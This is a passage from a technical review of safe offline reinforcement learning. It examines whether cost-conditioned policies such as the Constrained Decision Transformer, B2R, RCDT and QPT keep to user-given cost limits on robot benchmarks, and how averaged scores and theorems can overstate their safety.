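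If the data include episodes with no cost, a cost limit cannot fall below the recorded range, because costs are never negative. But a strict limit can still be rare in the data, or may never appear there together with the requested return.

A newer sweep in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* varies the requested return along with the cost limit. CDT stayed within its limits in three of the tasks but exceeded them in CarButton1 and PointButton1, where a simulated robot must press buttons while avoiding hazards. The paper attributes such errors to recorded costs being a noisy guide to expected cost, which is again the problem of luck. The sweep cannot show how much luck and scarce data each contributed to the violations.

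No published sweep appears to take the requested cost below the smallest recorded one. The closest evidence comes from return requests. If reward is 1 minus cost, asking for a higher return than any recorded episode earned is the same as asking for a lower cost than any recorded episode incurred.

### What happens with unsupported return requests

In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph tested a very small Decision Transformer on a grid with moving obstacles. The agent gets −1 for hitting an obstacle or wall, 0 for surviving without reaching the goal, and a positive reward for reaching the goal, with more for arriving sooner. Joseph requested a range of returns and plotted the average obtained for each as a calibration curve. If the agent always obtained the return requested, the curve would be a straight line.

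The actual curve was S-shaped. The policy was accurate for requests of −1, 0 and about 1, but not in between. Returns between −1 and 0 never occurred in training, and low positive returns were rare. Joseph adds that low positive returns are hard to produce, because the agent has to reach the goal after an exact number of steps while the obstacles move at random.

The policy had learned three distinct behaviours. At −1 it avoided the goal but not the obstacles, at 0 it avoided both, and at 0.9 it avoided the obstacles and entered the goal. If a cost limit worked like this, an operator who tightened it gradually might see little change and then a sudden one. Checking only a few well-covered limits would not reveal this. Joseph used a single-layer network, simplified to make it easier to analyse, so larger networks may behave more smoothly.

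Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied requests above the best recorded return, using simulated walking robots and recordings of different quality. With RvS, the actual return rose with the request until it was close to the best recorded return. With higher requests, the actual return could collapse, especially in the poorest dataset, where most episodes had low returns. With DT, the return levelled off instead.

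The researchers requested an expert's return from policies trained on mixed-quality recordings of HalfCheetah, a running robot. On a scale where an expert scores about 100, RvS scored −0.4 and DT scored 34.5. A user could try to avoid such low scores by requesting less, but the best request varied between datasets. For one walking robot, it was 80% of the best recorded return in one dataset and 100% in two others. Finding the best request requires trial runs, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

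Nguyen and colleagues suspected that DT keeps performing well on requests outside the data because it can ignore them. A transformer receives the state and the return-to-go as separate items and can give either one little weight. To test this, they joined the two into a single item, so the network could not ignore one and use the other. The actual return then followed the request closely, but fell quickly once the request went beyond the data.

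A policy that ignores an unfamiliar request may avoid a collapse, but asking for a lower cost will not make it safer, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it with a strict cost limit. CDT's levelling off may have the same cause, since it also reads the cost-to-go as a separate item.

Nguyen and colleagues made RvS level off too, by giving the best episodes more weight in training and by training the network to repeat the actions of those episodes when the requested return was higher than any in the data. These changes raised its average score by 18% and its HalfCheetah score from −0.4 to 40.4. RvS still did not deliver the requested returns, and the researchers leave open whether any method can reliably do so beyond the data. For the delivery robot, the equivalent training would teach the policy to repeat its safest recorded trips, which have a cost of 8, when given a limit of 3.

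## Do trained policies keep to the limits they are given?

Operators will often enter a cost limit well inside the recorded range. Several groups have measured whether the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) keeps to such limits. Whether it does depends heavily on the task, and it is least reliable when the limit is strict.

### The original five tasks

Liu and colleagues first tested CDT in 2023 on two kinds of task with simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots called ants. In the Run tasks, the robot must stay between two boundaries and under a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, the robot earns reward for running in a circle but must stay inside a region narrower than the circle. The cost limit was 10 unsafe steps. The table gives the normalized cost for CDT, for two weakened versions of it, and for a Decision Transformer with a cost input but none of CDT's other changes.

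| Policy | Ant-Run | Car-Circle | Car-Run | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| CDT without relabelled episodes | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.35 | 1.53 | 1.54 |
| CDT with deterministic actions | 1.42 | 1.43 | 17.53 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 4.55 |
| Decision Transformer with cost input | 1.32 | 2.14 | 11.83 | 2.38 | 4.43 | 4.42 |

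On average, CDT stayed within the limit in all five tasks, while the Decision Transformer with a cost input exceeded it in all five. In Car-Run, the Decision Transformer averaged about 118 unsafe steps when the limit was 10, and it earned slightly more reward than the best recorded episode. Giving the Decision Transformer the limit as an input was not enough to keep it within that limit.

CDT's success also depended on how it was trained. Without the relabelled episodes, it broke the limit in every task. It did even worse on average when it output a single action at each step instead of a probability distribution. Liu and colleagues suggest that small, consistent errors in a deterministic policy can accumulate and take the robot into situations the recordings do not cover.

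The main results cover five of the six combinations of three robots and two kinds of task. They omit Ant-Circle, where CDT has since done badly.

### A wider test

Su and colleagues report results for CDT on all 38 tasks in the DSRL benchmark. The cost limits were 20, 40 and 80 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 10, 20 and 40 for the others. For each task, the score is the average normalized cost over the three limits, with 20 episodes and three random seeds.

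By this measure, CDT exceeded its limits in 17 of the 38 tasks. Twelve of the 17 were among the 16 Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, in which a simple robot or a car reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes objects or drives in circles. CDT's normalized cost averaged 1.26 over the navigation tasks and reached 2.53 in the worst one. The other Safety-Gymnasium tasks involve five walking, running or swimming robots that must not go too fast. CDT stayed within its limits in all of these, with an average normalized cost of 0.41.

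Su and colleagues' method also fails in Ant-Circle and two of the car-circling tasks. They blame the recorded data, in which high rewards go together with high costs and there are too few examples of the precise control a robot needs near a boundary.

Other datasets make safety easy. Liu and colleagues removed the high-reward episodes that broke the limit, so that the best remaining episodes were safe. Standard offline methods that maximize only reward, with no cost input, then became much safer. A low cost score for CDT may likewise come from a dataset in which safety and reward hardly conflict, so it may be weak evidence that the policy obeys its cost input.

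Bai and colleagues retrained CDT with its published code and recommended settings. They used the same limits and five seeds, but left out the four button-pressing tasks. CDT exceeded its limits in 11 of the remaining 34 tasks, compared with 13 of the same tasks in Su and colleagues' results. The totals are close, but in six tasks CDT exceeded its limits in only one of the two papers.

| Task | Normalized cost, Su and colleagues | Normalized cost, Bai and colleagues |
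|---|---|---|
| PointCircle2 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| PointGoal1 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| BallRun | 1.16 | 0.62 |
| BallCircle | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| PointPush1 | 0.48 | 1.11 |
| PointPush2 | 0.65 | 1.69 |

Small differences could explain some of these reversals, but not the one in PointPush2, where the cost is 2.6 times as high in one paper as in the other. An engineer checking whether CDT is safe for a particular task could therefore get opposite answers from two papers that use the same benchmark. Both papers report nine of the same failures, including Ant-Circle, where the scores are 1.78 and 1.54.

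### Requested cost and actual cost

Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the actual cost of trained CDT policies against the requested cost. This shows how closely the cost follows the request, which a count of violations does not. They always requested the return of the best recorded episode and varied only the requested cost. Depending on the task, the actual cost was too high, far lower than necessary, or too high for some requests and too low for others.

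They also tested CDT on nine tasks, using the same trained policy for limits of 20 and 40 and averaging over five runs. Multiplying their normalized costs by the limit gives the actual costs.

| Task | Actual cost with a limit of 20 | Actual cost with a limit of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle | 45 | 32 |
| Drone-Circle | 22 | 40 |
| Car-Circle | 20 | 40 |
| Ant-Run | 18 | 44 |
| Ant-Velocity | 7 | 32 |
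| Drone-Run | 7 | 36 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 2 | 22 |
| HalfCheetah-Velocity | 1 | 2 |
| Walker2d-Velocity | 0 | 0 |

CDT broke the limit of 20 in two tasks, Ant-Circle and Drone-Circle. It broke the limit of 40 only in Ant-Run, where it had kept to the limit of 20. Testing a policy at one limit therefore doesn't reliably show how it will behave at another, even a looser one.

In Car-Circle, the cost matched the limit almost exactly, doubling when the limit doubled. In Ant-Circle, tightening the limit from 40 to 20 would have raised the cost by about 40%. In the last two tasks, the cost barely changed with the limit. That may be harmless, because a robot that can do well without breaking any rules doesn't need to use its allowance.

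Two violations in nine tasks may also make CDT look more reliable than it is, because the nine include none of the navigation tasks that caused most of its failures on the full benchmark.

Su and colleagues tried to correct for overshooting by requesting a lower cost limit than the real one. In three of four tasks, requesting 70% of the real limit lowered the cost by 27% to 38%, roughly as intended. In the fourth, a driving task called mediummean, it barely reduced the cost, from 1.92 to 1.85 times the real limit.

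Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GAS*, scored strict and loose limits separately. Their strict limits were 10%, 20% and 30% of the maximum cost for each task, and their loose limits were 70%, 80% and 90%. They ran ten episodes for each of five seeds. At the strict limits, CDT's average cost was too high in 8 of 12 tasks. The eight tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, the simulator behind the Run and Circle tasks, allow a direct comparison:

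| Limits | Tasks over the limit | Average normalized cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 of 8 | 1.12 |
| Loose | 0 of 8 | 0.76 |

The researchers also varied the limit in steps from 10% to 90% of the maximum. Most violations again occurred below 30%, while at higher limits CDT tended to be too cautious and earned less reward than it could have. Its cost changed with the limit, but not enough. This is a concern for safety because people are likely to set strict limits when violations are most serious.

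### Methods trained for a single limit

Many methods that fix the limit during training do no better. Su and colleagues' results include imitation of only the safe episodes (safe-only imitation) and four other methods:

- BCQ-Lag favours actions similar to those in the recordings and uses a penalty multiplier to control cost.
- COptiDICE estimates how to reweight the recorded data to match the best policy within the limit.
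- CPQ treats actions unlike those in the recordings as unsafe.
- TraC sorts episodes into desirable and undesirable ones, then learns to imitate the first group and avoid the second.

The table counts the tasks in which each method's average normalized cost was above 1.

| Method | Navigation (16 tasks) | Velocity (5) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | Driving (9) | All 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 12 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 17 |
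| BCQ-Lag | 11 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 30 |
| COptiDICE | 12 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| CPQ | 12 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| Safe-only imitation | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| TraC | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE broke the limit far more often than CDT, although both build it into training. Their violations were also larger. In one velocity task, BCQ-Lag's average cost was 18 times the limit. In other tests, BCQ-Lag broke the limit in all five original CDT tasks, and in eight of Wachi and colleagues' nine tasks when the limit was 20.

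CPQ's total is close to CDT's, but it often kept its limits by earning very little reward. It broke none of the driving limits, yet its average reward on those tasks was −0.06, on a scale where 0 is the lowest return and 1 the highest. In Wachi and colleagues' tests with a limit of 20, CPQ stayed within the limit in eight tasks but earned at most 0.22 in seven of them.

Policies that aren't conditioned on a limit can break limits too. In their comparison, Bai and colleagues gave each method that depends on a fixed limit a separate model for each of the three limits, but used a single CDT model for all three. CDT is a reasonable choice among these methods for someone who needs many limits.

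TraC and safe-only imitation weaken that case, because their policies keep to the limits in most of these tasks. Both learn from whole episodes that the designer has sorted or filtered. Their rewards are lower, though not always by much. TraC's average reward was 0.61 in the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, compared with 0.68 for CDT, and 0.40 in the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, compared with 0.54 for CDT. An operator with one fixed, important limit would probably do better to train a policy for that limit.

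### What a passing score can hide

DSRL scores usually combine three limits, so a policy can pass while breaking one of them. Suppose a policy ignores its input and always has a cost of c. With limits of 10, 20 and 40, its average normalized cost is

(c/10 + c/20 + c/40) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.058c,

which is below 1 if c is at most 17. A policy that always costs 17 therefore counts as safe, with a score of 0.99, even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 70% and does not respond to the limit at all.

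This can happen with real policies too. In an easy driving task, Su and colleagues' own method had normalized costs of 0.26, 1.08 and 0.81 at the three limits. The average is 0.72, which is below 1 even though the method exceeded the middle limit.

Averaging over episodes and training runs also hides violations. None of the main results in these five papers give the share of episodes that stayed within the limit, so a user who needs protection in every episode cannot tell how often a policy would fail. Some papers give a standard deviation, which can show that some results exceeded the limit. For CDT in Ant-Run under strict limits, Liu, Li and colleagues report an average normalized cost of 0.93, where the limit is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.46. If every result had been between 0 and 1, the standard deviation could have been at most about 0.26, so some of the results behind this passing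 score must have been above the limit.

The number of episodes also matters for scores close to 1. If the standard deviation of an episode's cost is as large as the limit, an average over 60 episodes has a standard error of about 13% of the limit. Eight of CDT's 38 scores in Su and colleagues' results lie between 0.9 and 1.1, where an error of that size could easily turn a pass into a failure.

The requested return can also affect results greatly, but the main tables of Su and colleagues and of Bai and colleagues don't list it. When Wachi and colleagues searched for better requested values of return and cost, instead of entering the highest recorded return and the limit itself, the normalized cost in Ant-Circle fell from 2.23 to 0.77.

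A different requested return might also explain a discrepancy within Su and colleagues' paper. In the mediummean driving task, CDT has a normalized cost of 0.75 in the main results but 1.92 in the test of lower requests, with the full limit as the requested cost. Both figures are averages over three limits, 20 episodes and three seeds. The reward is also higher in the second case, at 0.81 compared with 0.45, as one would expect if that policy had been asked for a higher return. Su and colleagues do not explain the difference, so this is a guess.

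If researchers choose the requested return for each task by trying several and keeping the best, an operator who has only the recordings may get a higher safety cost from the same network.

The simulators' lack of randomness also favours conditioned policies, and the researchers tested each policy in the simulator that had produced its training data. A real robot would have to deal with worn tyres, faulty sensors and people who behave unpredictably. Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to see how the Decision Transformer's reward would change, but none of the comparisons above include a similar test for CDT's cost.

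## Can different training make the input act as a limit?

A robot that finishes with a cost of 3 has met a cost limit of 10. But ordinary training labels each episode with its exact cost, so a policy given a limit of 10 imitates the episodes whose cost was exactly 10.

Learning each limit only from episodes whose cost exactly matches it wastes data. Suppose the recorded episodes are divided equally among each whole-number cost from 1 to 50, and the limit is 10. Only 2% of the episodes have a cost of exactly 10, but 20% have a cost of 10 or less, and all of those show how to stay within the limit.

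It also leaves no room for error. Su and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified driving task in which a car earns more reward at higher speeds but incurs a cost above a speed of 10. A policy trained only on episodes at the limit kept overcorrecting and often drove too fast. A policy that also learned from slower episodes drove smoothly and stayed below 10. Su and colleagues attribute the problem to CDT handling its cost and return inputs in the same way, even though cost determines which policies are acceptable and return ranks the acceptable ones.

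### Relabelling impossible requests

CDT's training already includes a partial remedy. Liu and colleagues add relabelled episodes for pairs of return and cost that no recorded episode achieved. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Pick a cost κ at random between the lowest and highest recorded costs.
2. Pick a return ρ above the best return recorded at that cost.
3. Among the recorded episodes with a cost of at most κ, find the one with the highest return.
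4. Copy that episode and keep its actions, but add a constant to every return-to-go so that the first one is ρ, and another constant to every cost-to-go so that the first one is κ.

Suppose four recorded episodes have returns of 60, 80, 70 and 95 and costs of 4, 9, 10 and 30. The algorithm picks a cost limit of 10 and a target return of 90. The best episode within that limit returned 80 at a cost of 9. In the relabelled copy of that episode, the return-to-go starts at 90 and ends at 10, while the cost-to-go starts at 10 and ends at 1. The network therefore learns to stay within the cost limit and fall short of the target return when it cannot meet both.

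Relabelling episodes for training more than halved CDT's mean normalized cost, from 1.54 to 0.72. It lowered the average reward only from 85 to 83, on a scale where 100 is the best recorded return. Removing the training bonus for varied actions mattered much less, raising the mean cost from 0.72 to 0.74.

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar test on two other tasks. Relabelled data lowered the normalized cost from 1.49 to 0.65 in HopperVelocity, where a one-legged robot must not move too fast, but only from 1.00 to 0.94 in a driving task called harddense.

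Relabelling has two weaknesses. The ordinary episodes keep their exact labels, so the number still mostly means "exactly this much" for any request the recordings can meet. The algorithm also searches for the highest return at a low cost, which is where lucky episodes are most likely to be.

In the earlier example with two routes, 40% of the recorded trips took route A and had no accident. Suppose route A is also faster and so earns a higher return. The algorithm then copies accident-free trips on A even when κ is 1, although route A has an average cost of 4. Because lucky episodes can disrupt relabelling, Liu and colleagues copy an episode close to the best one instead of always the best, and they discard episodes with isolated combinations of return and cost. These steps can remove rare lucky episodes, but not lucky episodes that make up 40% of the data.

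### Moving every safe episode to the limit

Su and colleagues' method, Boundary-to-Region (B2R), applies relabelling to the whole dataset. It first discards every episode whose total cost exceeds κ. If a remaining episode has a total cost of C, B2R adds κ − C to each of its cost-to-go labels, so the first label is always κ.

Take an invented episode of five steps with a total cost of 2, and suppose κ is 5. B2R adds 3 to every label.

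| Step | Cost incurred | Original cost-to-go | Shifted cost-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In use, the program starts with the limit of 5 and subtracts each cost as it occurs. If the robot repeats this episode, the network receives 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3, as in training. With the original labels, a request for 5 would have matched other episodes.

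A line of algebra shows how much the shift changes the input. The original cost-to-go equals C minus the cost so far, so the shifted one is

(C − cost so far) + (κ − C) = κ − cost so far.

The episode's total cost cancels out, so the input is just the remaining allowance and contains no information about what happened later in the recorded episode. B2R therefore amounts to imitating safe episodes, given a requested return and the remaining allowance at each step. Its safety comes mainly from the choice of episodes. If an operator enters 3 in a policy trained for 5, the network receives the number it would normally receive after two unsafe steps.

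Su and colleagues also tried multiplying the labels by κ/C, spreading the extra allowance evenly over the episode, and assigning it to random steps. Adding a constant gave the best overall balance of reward and cost. Multiplying led to more violations in some tasks, probably because the labels no longer match those the program shows in use. In the example, multiplying gives 5, 5, 2.5, 2.5 and 0, but the program would show 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3.

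On 35 of the 38 tasks in the DSRL benchmark, B2R kept its average normalized cost below 1. CDT did so on 21 and safe-only imitation on 31. The table compares B2R with safe-only imitation, which learns from the same filtered data.

| Tasks | B2R, normalized cost | B2R, reward | Safe-only imitation, normalized cost | Safe-only imitation, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (21) | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
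| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Driving (9) | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.18 |

B2R earned more reward in every group, and four times as much in the driving tasks. It exceeded the limit in CarCircle1 (2.14), CarCircle2 (1.90) and AntCircle (1.36). Safe-only imitation had a lower cost than B2R in CarCircle1 and AntCircle. The requested return may have pushed B2R towards riskier episodes, though the experiments do not test this.

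Removing either the filter or the shift raised the cost in most of the nine tasks that Su and colleagues used for this comparison. Restoring the standard way of encoding each step's position in the sequence, which B2R replaces, also raised the cost in most of them, so not all of B2R's advantage over CDT comes from the new labels.

Strict limits leave fewer episodes to learn from. With limits of 5 or 10, B2R stayed within the limit in all six tasks tested, though barely in BallCircle (0.98) and AntVelocity (0.99). Su and colleagues also kept the limit at 10 and randomly discarded some of the safe episodes.

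| Task | Normalized cost with 5% of safe episodes | With 20% | With 50% | With all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 2.50 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| DroneCircle | 2.37 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| easysparse (driving) | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| mediummean (driving) | 0.33 | 2.57 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

They describe the decline as graceful, which fits the two circle tasks down to 20% of the data. But in mediummean, the policy was safe with 5% of the data and far over the limit with 20%. Each figure comes from only three training runs, so a user with a small dataset could not tell which result to expect.

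The filter also keeps episodes that stayed within the limit by luck. For the two-route robot with a limit of 1, B2R would keep the accident-free trips on route A, so the average cost would still be about 2.3, as calculated earlier. If route A has a higher return, requesting a high return would make the policy choose it more often and raise that average.

### One policy for several limits

The main version of B2R lacks much of CDT's flexibility. Its training data depend on the limit κ, so an operator who changes κ has to filter the recordings and train again.

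Su and colleagues also tested a single policy trained for several limits. They filtered and shifted the data separately for limits of 10, 20 and 40, then merged the three sets for training. An episode with a cost of 3 therefore appears three times, labelled once for each limit. The actual costs in the table are the normalized costs they reported, multiplied by the limits.

| Task | Limit | Actual cost, one policy for all limits | Actual cost, separate policies |
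|---|---|---|---|
| easysparse | 10 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| easysparse | 20 | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| easysparse | 40 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| BallCircle | 10 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| BallCircle | 20 | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| BallCircle | 40 | 15.6 | 6.4 |
| AntVelocity | 10 | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| AntVelocity | 20 | 10.6 | 9.2 |
| AntVelocity | 40 | 12.8 | 13.6 |

The shared policy stayed within the limit in eight of nine cases, and the separate policies also exceeded it in the remaining case. In BallCircle, raising the limit from 20 to 40 hardly changed the shared policy's cost. That is acceptable if the input is a limit, but it would be an error if the input were a requested value. At the strictest limit, the shared policy had a higher cost than the separate one in all three tasks.

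This evidence is encouraging but narrow, because the experiment used only limits that were in the training data. It does not show what the policy would do with a limit of 15 or 30. A designer could cover the missing limits by labelling each episode with many limits, since an episode with a cost of 3 is a valid example for every limit from 3 upwards. The network would still have to learn how behaviour should differ between limits, and the lowest-cost episodes would appear under all of them.

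### What B2R's guarantee assumes

Su and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee for B2R. Suppose an episode has H steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let σ be the average error per step in the policy's predictions of its own cost, and let δ be a safety margin in its planned cost. Prediction errors use up part of the margin and leave an effective margin of m = δ − σH. If m is positive, the theorem states that

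P(C ≤ κ) ≥ 1 − exp(−m² ÷ 2H),

E[C] ≤ κ − m.

With 1,000 steps and an effective margin of 20, the exponent is −400/2,000, or −0.2. The guaranteed probability of staying within the limit is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. A 95% guarantee requires an effective margin of about 77, while the limits in the benchmark range from 10 to 80.

The printed proof also has a gap. It assumes that the planned cost is at least δ/2 below κ, then allows prediction errors to increase the cost by as much as δ. This shows only that the actual cost is at most κ + δ/2, which is above the limit. Both parts of the theorem follow if the planned cost is at least δ below κ.

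With that correction, a simpler argument often gives a much better bound. The total error is at most σH on average, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it exceeds δ is at most σH/δ. If δ is 22 and σH is 2, the effective margin is again 20, but the policy now breaks the limit in at most about 9% of episodes.

The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the assumptions, which are hard to check. B2R's network outputs actions but not a cost prediction, so an engineer cannot measure σ or find out what cost the policy has planned. The filter doesn't create a margin, because it keeps episodes with costs right up to κ. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when the agent meets unfamiliar states or when its plan is too optimistic.

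### Adding a learned estimate of future cost

Neither form of relabelling separates careful episodes from lucky ones. ESPER tries to separate them by grouping similar behaviour. Other methods train an additional network, a cost critic, to predict the average cost that will follow an action, across both lucky and unlucky examples of that action. Training moves the critic's prediction for each step towards the cost just incurred plus its prediction for the next step.

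In the two-route example, an accurate critic predicts a cost of 4 for route A and 1 for route B. If the program rejects every action with a predicted cost above the limit, a limit of 1 leaves only route B.

With a critic, a small error in the cost estimate learned from fixed recordings can make an unsafe policy look safe, a problem that CDT avoids.

#### A penalty during training

Bai and colleagues add a cost critic to CDT in a method called RCDT, the Return-Cost Regularized Constrained Decision Transformer. Training minimizes

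weighted imitation error − η × predicted return + λ × predicted cost.

The weights favour recorded episodes with high return and low cost, and η is a constant. The penalty λ changes during training, as in older methods that fix the limit in advance, but here it rises when the critic's average predicted cost, Ĵ, is above a reference level the designer sets for each dataset, and falls when Ĵ is below it. The user's limit still enters only as the first cost-to-go, so one trained policy can accept different limits.

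RCDT exceeded its limits in 5 of 34 tasks, compared with 11 for CDT in the same tests, and it earned more reward on average in all three groups of tasks. Its highest normalized cost was 2.46, in CarCircle2. In CarCircle1, RCDT had a higher cost than CDT (2.14 against 1.78). Nine of its 29 passing scores were between 0.95 and 0.99, so a small measurement error could turn several into failures.

Bai and colleagues tested the penalty in three tasks with speed limits. Removing it while keeping the other changes raised the normalized cost from 0.46 to 0.82 for a swimming robot, from 0.45 to 0.54 for a hopping one and from 0.01 to 0.08 for a walking one. All three robots still stayed within their limits. The experiment doesn't show whether the penalty accounts for the improvement in the harder navigation tasks.

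The penalty also makes the policy more cautious in general without tying its cost to the user's limit. Suppose the reference level is 40, and the policy has a cost of 30 when the user's limit is 20 and a cost of 40 when the limit is 80. If both limits are equally common in training, the average cost is 35. This is below the reference level, so λ falls even though the policy exceeds the limit of 20 every time it is given.

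Ĵ can understate an episode's total cost because it averages predictions from all parts of the episode, including late ones, when little cost remains. If cost accumulates evenly and the critic counts all future cost equally, Ĵ is only about half the total. A policy with a total cost of 70 would then have a Ĵ of about 35 and appear to be below a reference level of 40. A designer can compensate by choosing a lower reference level, but has to find the right one by experiment.

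#### A check on each action

The Q-learning Penalized Transformer (QPT), from 2026, uses critics both in training and while the agent acts. Its training objective also rewards a high predicted return and penalizes predicted cost, with fixed weights for each. When the agent acts, the program adds three steps to CDT's loop:

1. It gives the network several requested returns, all with the same cost-to-go, and gets a candidate action for each.
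2. The critics predict the return and cost that would follow each candidate.
3. The program discards candidates with a predicted cost above the cost-to-go and carries out the remaining one with the highest predicted return.

In QPT, the cost limit can block an action, which it cannot do in CDT. With a limit of 10, QPT's average cost stayed within the limit in all 38 DSRL tasks, while CDT's exceeded it in 15. Safe-only imitation stayed within the limit in 37 tasks but earned less reward, averaging 0.36 in the driving tasks against QPT's 0.71. When the researchers varied the limit in five tasks, QPT stayed within it in all five, including the two button-pressing tasks where CDT did not.

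The researchers' selection method makes these results look more reliable than they would be for an operator. For each method, they reported the configuration with the highest reward among those whose measured costs were within the limit. QPT has 13 scores between 0.90 and 0.99 and none above 1, as one would expect when configurations are chosen after their costs are measured. An operator who has only recordings cannot choose this way, and some of those 13 scores might rise above 1 in a fresh set of episodes.

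The researchers also measured how much each part of QPT contributes. All the versions below use relabelled data.

| Version | Cost, harddense | Reward, harddense | Cost, HopperVelocity | Reward, HopperVelocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critics | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Critics for the action check only | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Critics in training only | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
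| Critics for both | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

Using the critics in training lowered the cost more than the action check did. But every version was already within the limit, so the check had few violations to prevent. The button-pressing tasks would have been a more informative test, because CDT's cost there was five to seven times the limit in three of four cases.

The check depends on the accuracy of the critic's cost predictions, and some of QPT's design choices could make those too low. QPT trains two cost critics and bases further learning on the smaller of their predictions. This is a standard way to avoid overestimating returns, but it tends to underestimate costs, so using the larger prediction would be more cautious. If each critic has an independent, zero-mean, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4, the smaller prediction is on average about 2.3 below the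 true cost.

The cost critic also discounts future costs, while the cost-to-go it is compared with falls by the full amount of each cost. Suppose a policy averages a cost of 0.05 per step for 1,000 steps, or 50 in total. With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic's prediction is only about 5, so the action would pass the check with a limit of 10. The size of this error depends on the discount factor and on when the costs occur.

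The program also needs a safe action to choose from, but all the candidates come from the same policy, so they may all fail the check. This is most likely after the agent has used up its allowance, because no predicted cost can then be below the cost-to-go.

A theorem in the same paper assumes that training with the critics increases the probability of choosing the lowest-cost action at each step by σ_c. It then subtracts Hσ_c from the earlier bound for nearly deterministic environments. The theorem therefore does not prove that the critics improve safety, and it does not establish that the cost stays below the user's limit.

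#### Other uses of a cost estimate

Guo and colleagues proposed the constraint-conditioned actor-critic (CCAC) in 2025. Both its policy and its critic depend on the cost limit. The critic's predictions can therefore differ between a strict limit and a loose one, whereas RCDT applies a single penalty to all requests. But the critic then has to be accurate at every limit, including those with few recorded episodes.

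Diffusion models offer another way to use a cost estimate. They can produce a plan for a whole stretch of an episode by refining random noise in many small steps, and the estimate can guide each step towards lower-cost plans. TREBI, a 2023 method by Lin and colleagues, generates safe episodes with a diffusion model to meet limits set at the time of use. This kind of guidance makes high-cost plans less likely but does not rule them out. The estimate also has to be accurate for the plans the model generates, which may be unlike anything in the recordings.

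CAPS, by Chemingui and colleagues (2025), takes a standard method that learns from critics and adds a separate component to enforce the limit. In the QPT tests, it exceeded the limit of 10 on 13 of 38 tasks, so such a component does not ensure safety by itself.

Brahmanage and Kumar's method comes closest to treating the input as a limit. It checks each action against the lowest average cost still achievable, whereas QPT's critic predicts the cost if the current policy continues. The lowest cost remains achievable only if the agent keeps choosing actions that allow it, so the program must repeat the check at every step. Searching for the lowest cost also tends to select actions whose costs the critic has underestimated.

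## Can the input be calibrated before it is relied on?

An operator can calibrate the input by measuring the average cost the trained policy incurs at each requested value. If the cost limit is 20 and the policy averages 18 when the requested value is 12, the operator can enter 12 instead of 20.

Requesting 70% of the real limit worked in only three of Su and colleagues' four tasks, so a fixed correction is not enough. Wachi and colleagues propose measuring each policy instead, and prove a theorem suggesting that a few measurements can be enough.

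### Predicting one setting from another

Let z be a setting of both inputs, the requested return and the requested cost, and let J(z) be the average return and cost that the trained policy delivers. According to the theorem,

J(z) − z = (H² ÷ √n) × F(z) + bias,

apart from terms that shrink faster than 1/√n. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, n is the number of recorded episodes, and F is a random function with an average of zero.

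The bias comes from luck in the recordings, as in the bound by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, and from the network's limited ability to represent the ideal policy. The F term comes from training on one finite set of episodes. A new set from the same source would give a different F, but F is fixed once training ends, and an operator can measure its effect.

F is also smooth, provided the network responds smoothly to its inputs. This makes calibration practical because the operator doesn't have to test every setting separately. If a request of 10 gives a cost of 14 and a request of 12 gives 16, a request of 11 probably gives about 15.

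The theorem makes three kinds of assumption:

- Near-determinism: large surprises are rare, though rewards and costs may vary slightly around their expected values.
- Coverage: the recordings include outcomes around z, and their frequency changes little between neighbouring outcomes.
- Regularity: the network can come close to the ideal policy, and training has a single best solution, which it finds.

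Allowing small variations matters when costs are continuous, because the earlier bound needs recorded episodes with exactly the requested value, and there may be none with a cost of exactly 9.73.

The theorem is more useful for understanding how the error scales than for estimating its size. With 200 steps and 1,000 recorded episodes, H²/√n is about 1,265, while the highest possible cost is 200, so the error is small only if F is very small. Halving H²/√n takes four times as many episodes.

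Wachi and colleagues also prove only that the bias is small under their assumptions, not that it is smooth. In the two-route example, a request for 0 gives an average cost of 4 and a request for 1 gives an average cost of 1. Measurements can reveal that the cost falls as the request rises, but they can miss a sudden jump between two measured settings. Joseph found an S-shaped curve for returns, so the response can be quite uneven.

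### Searching from a safe start

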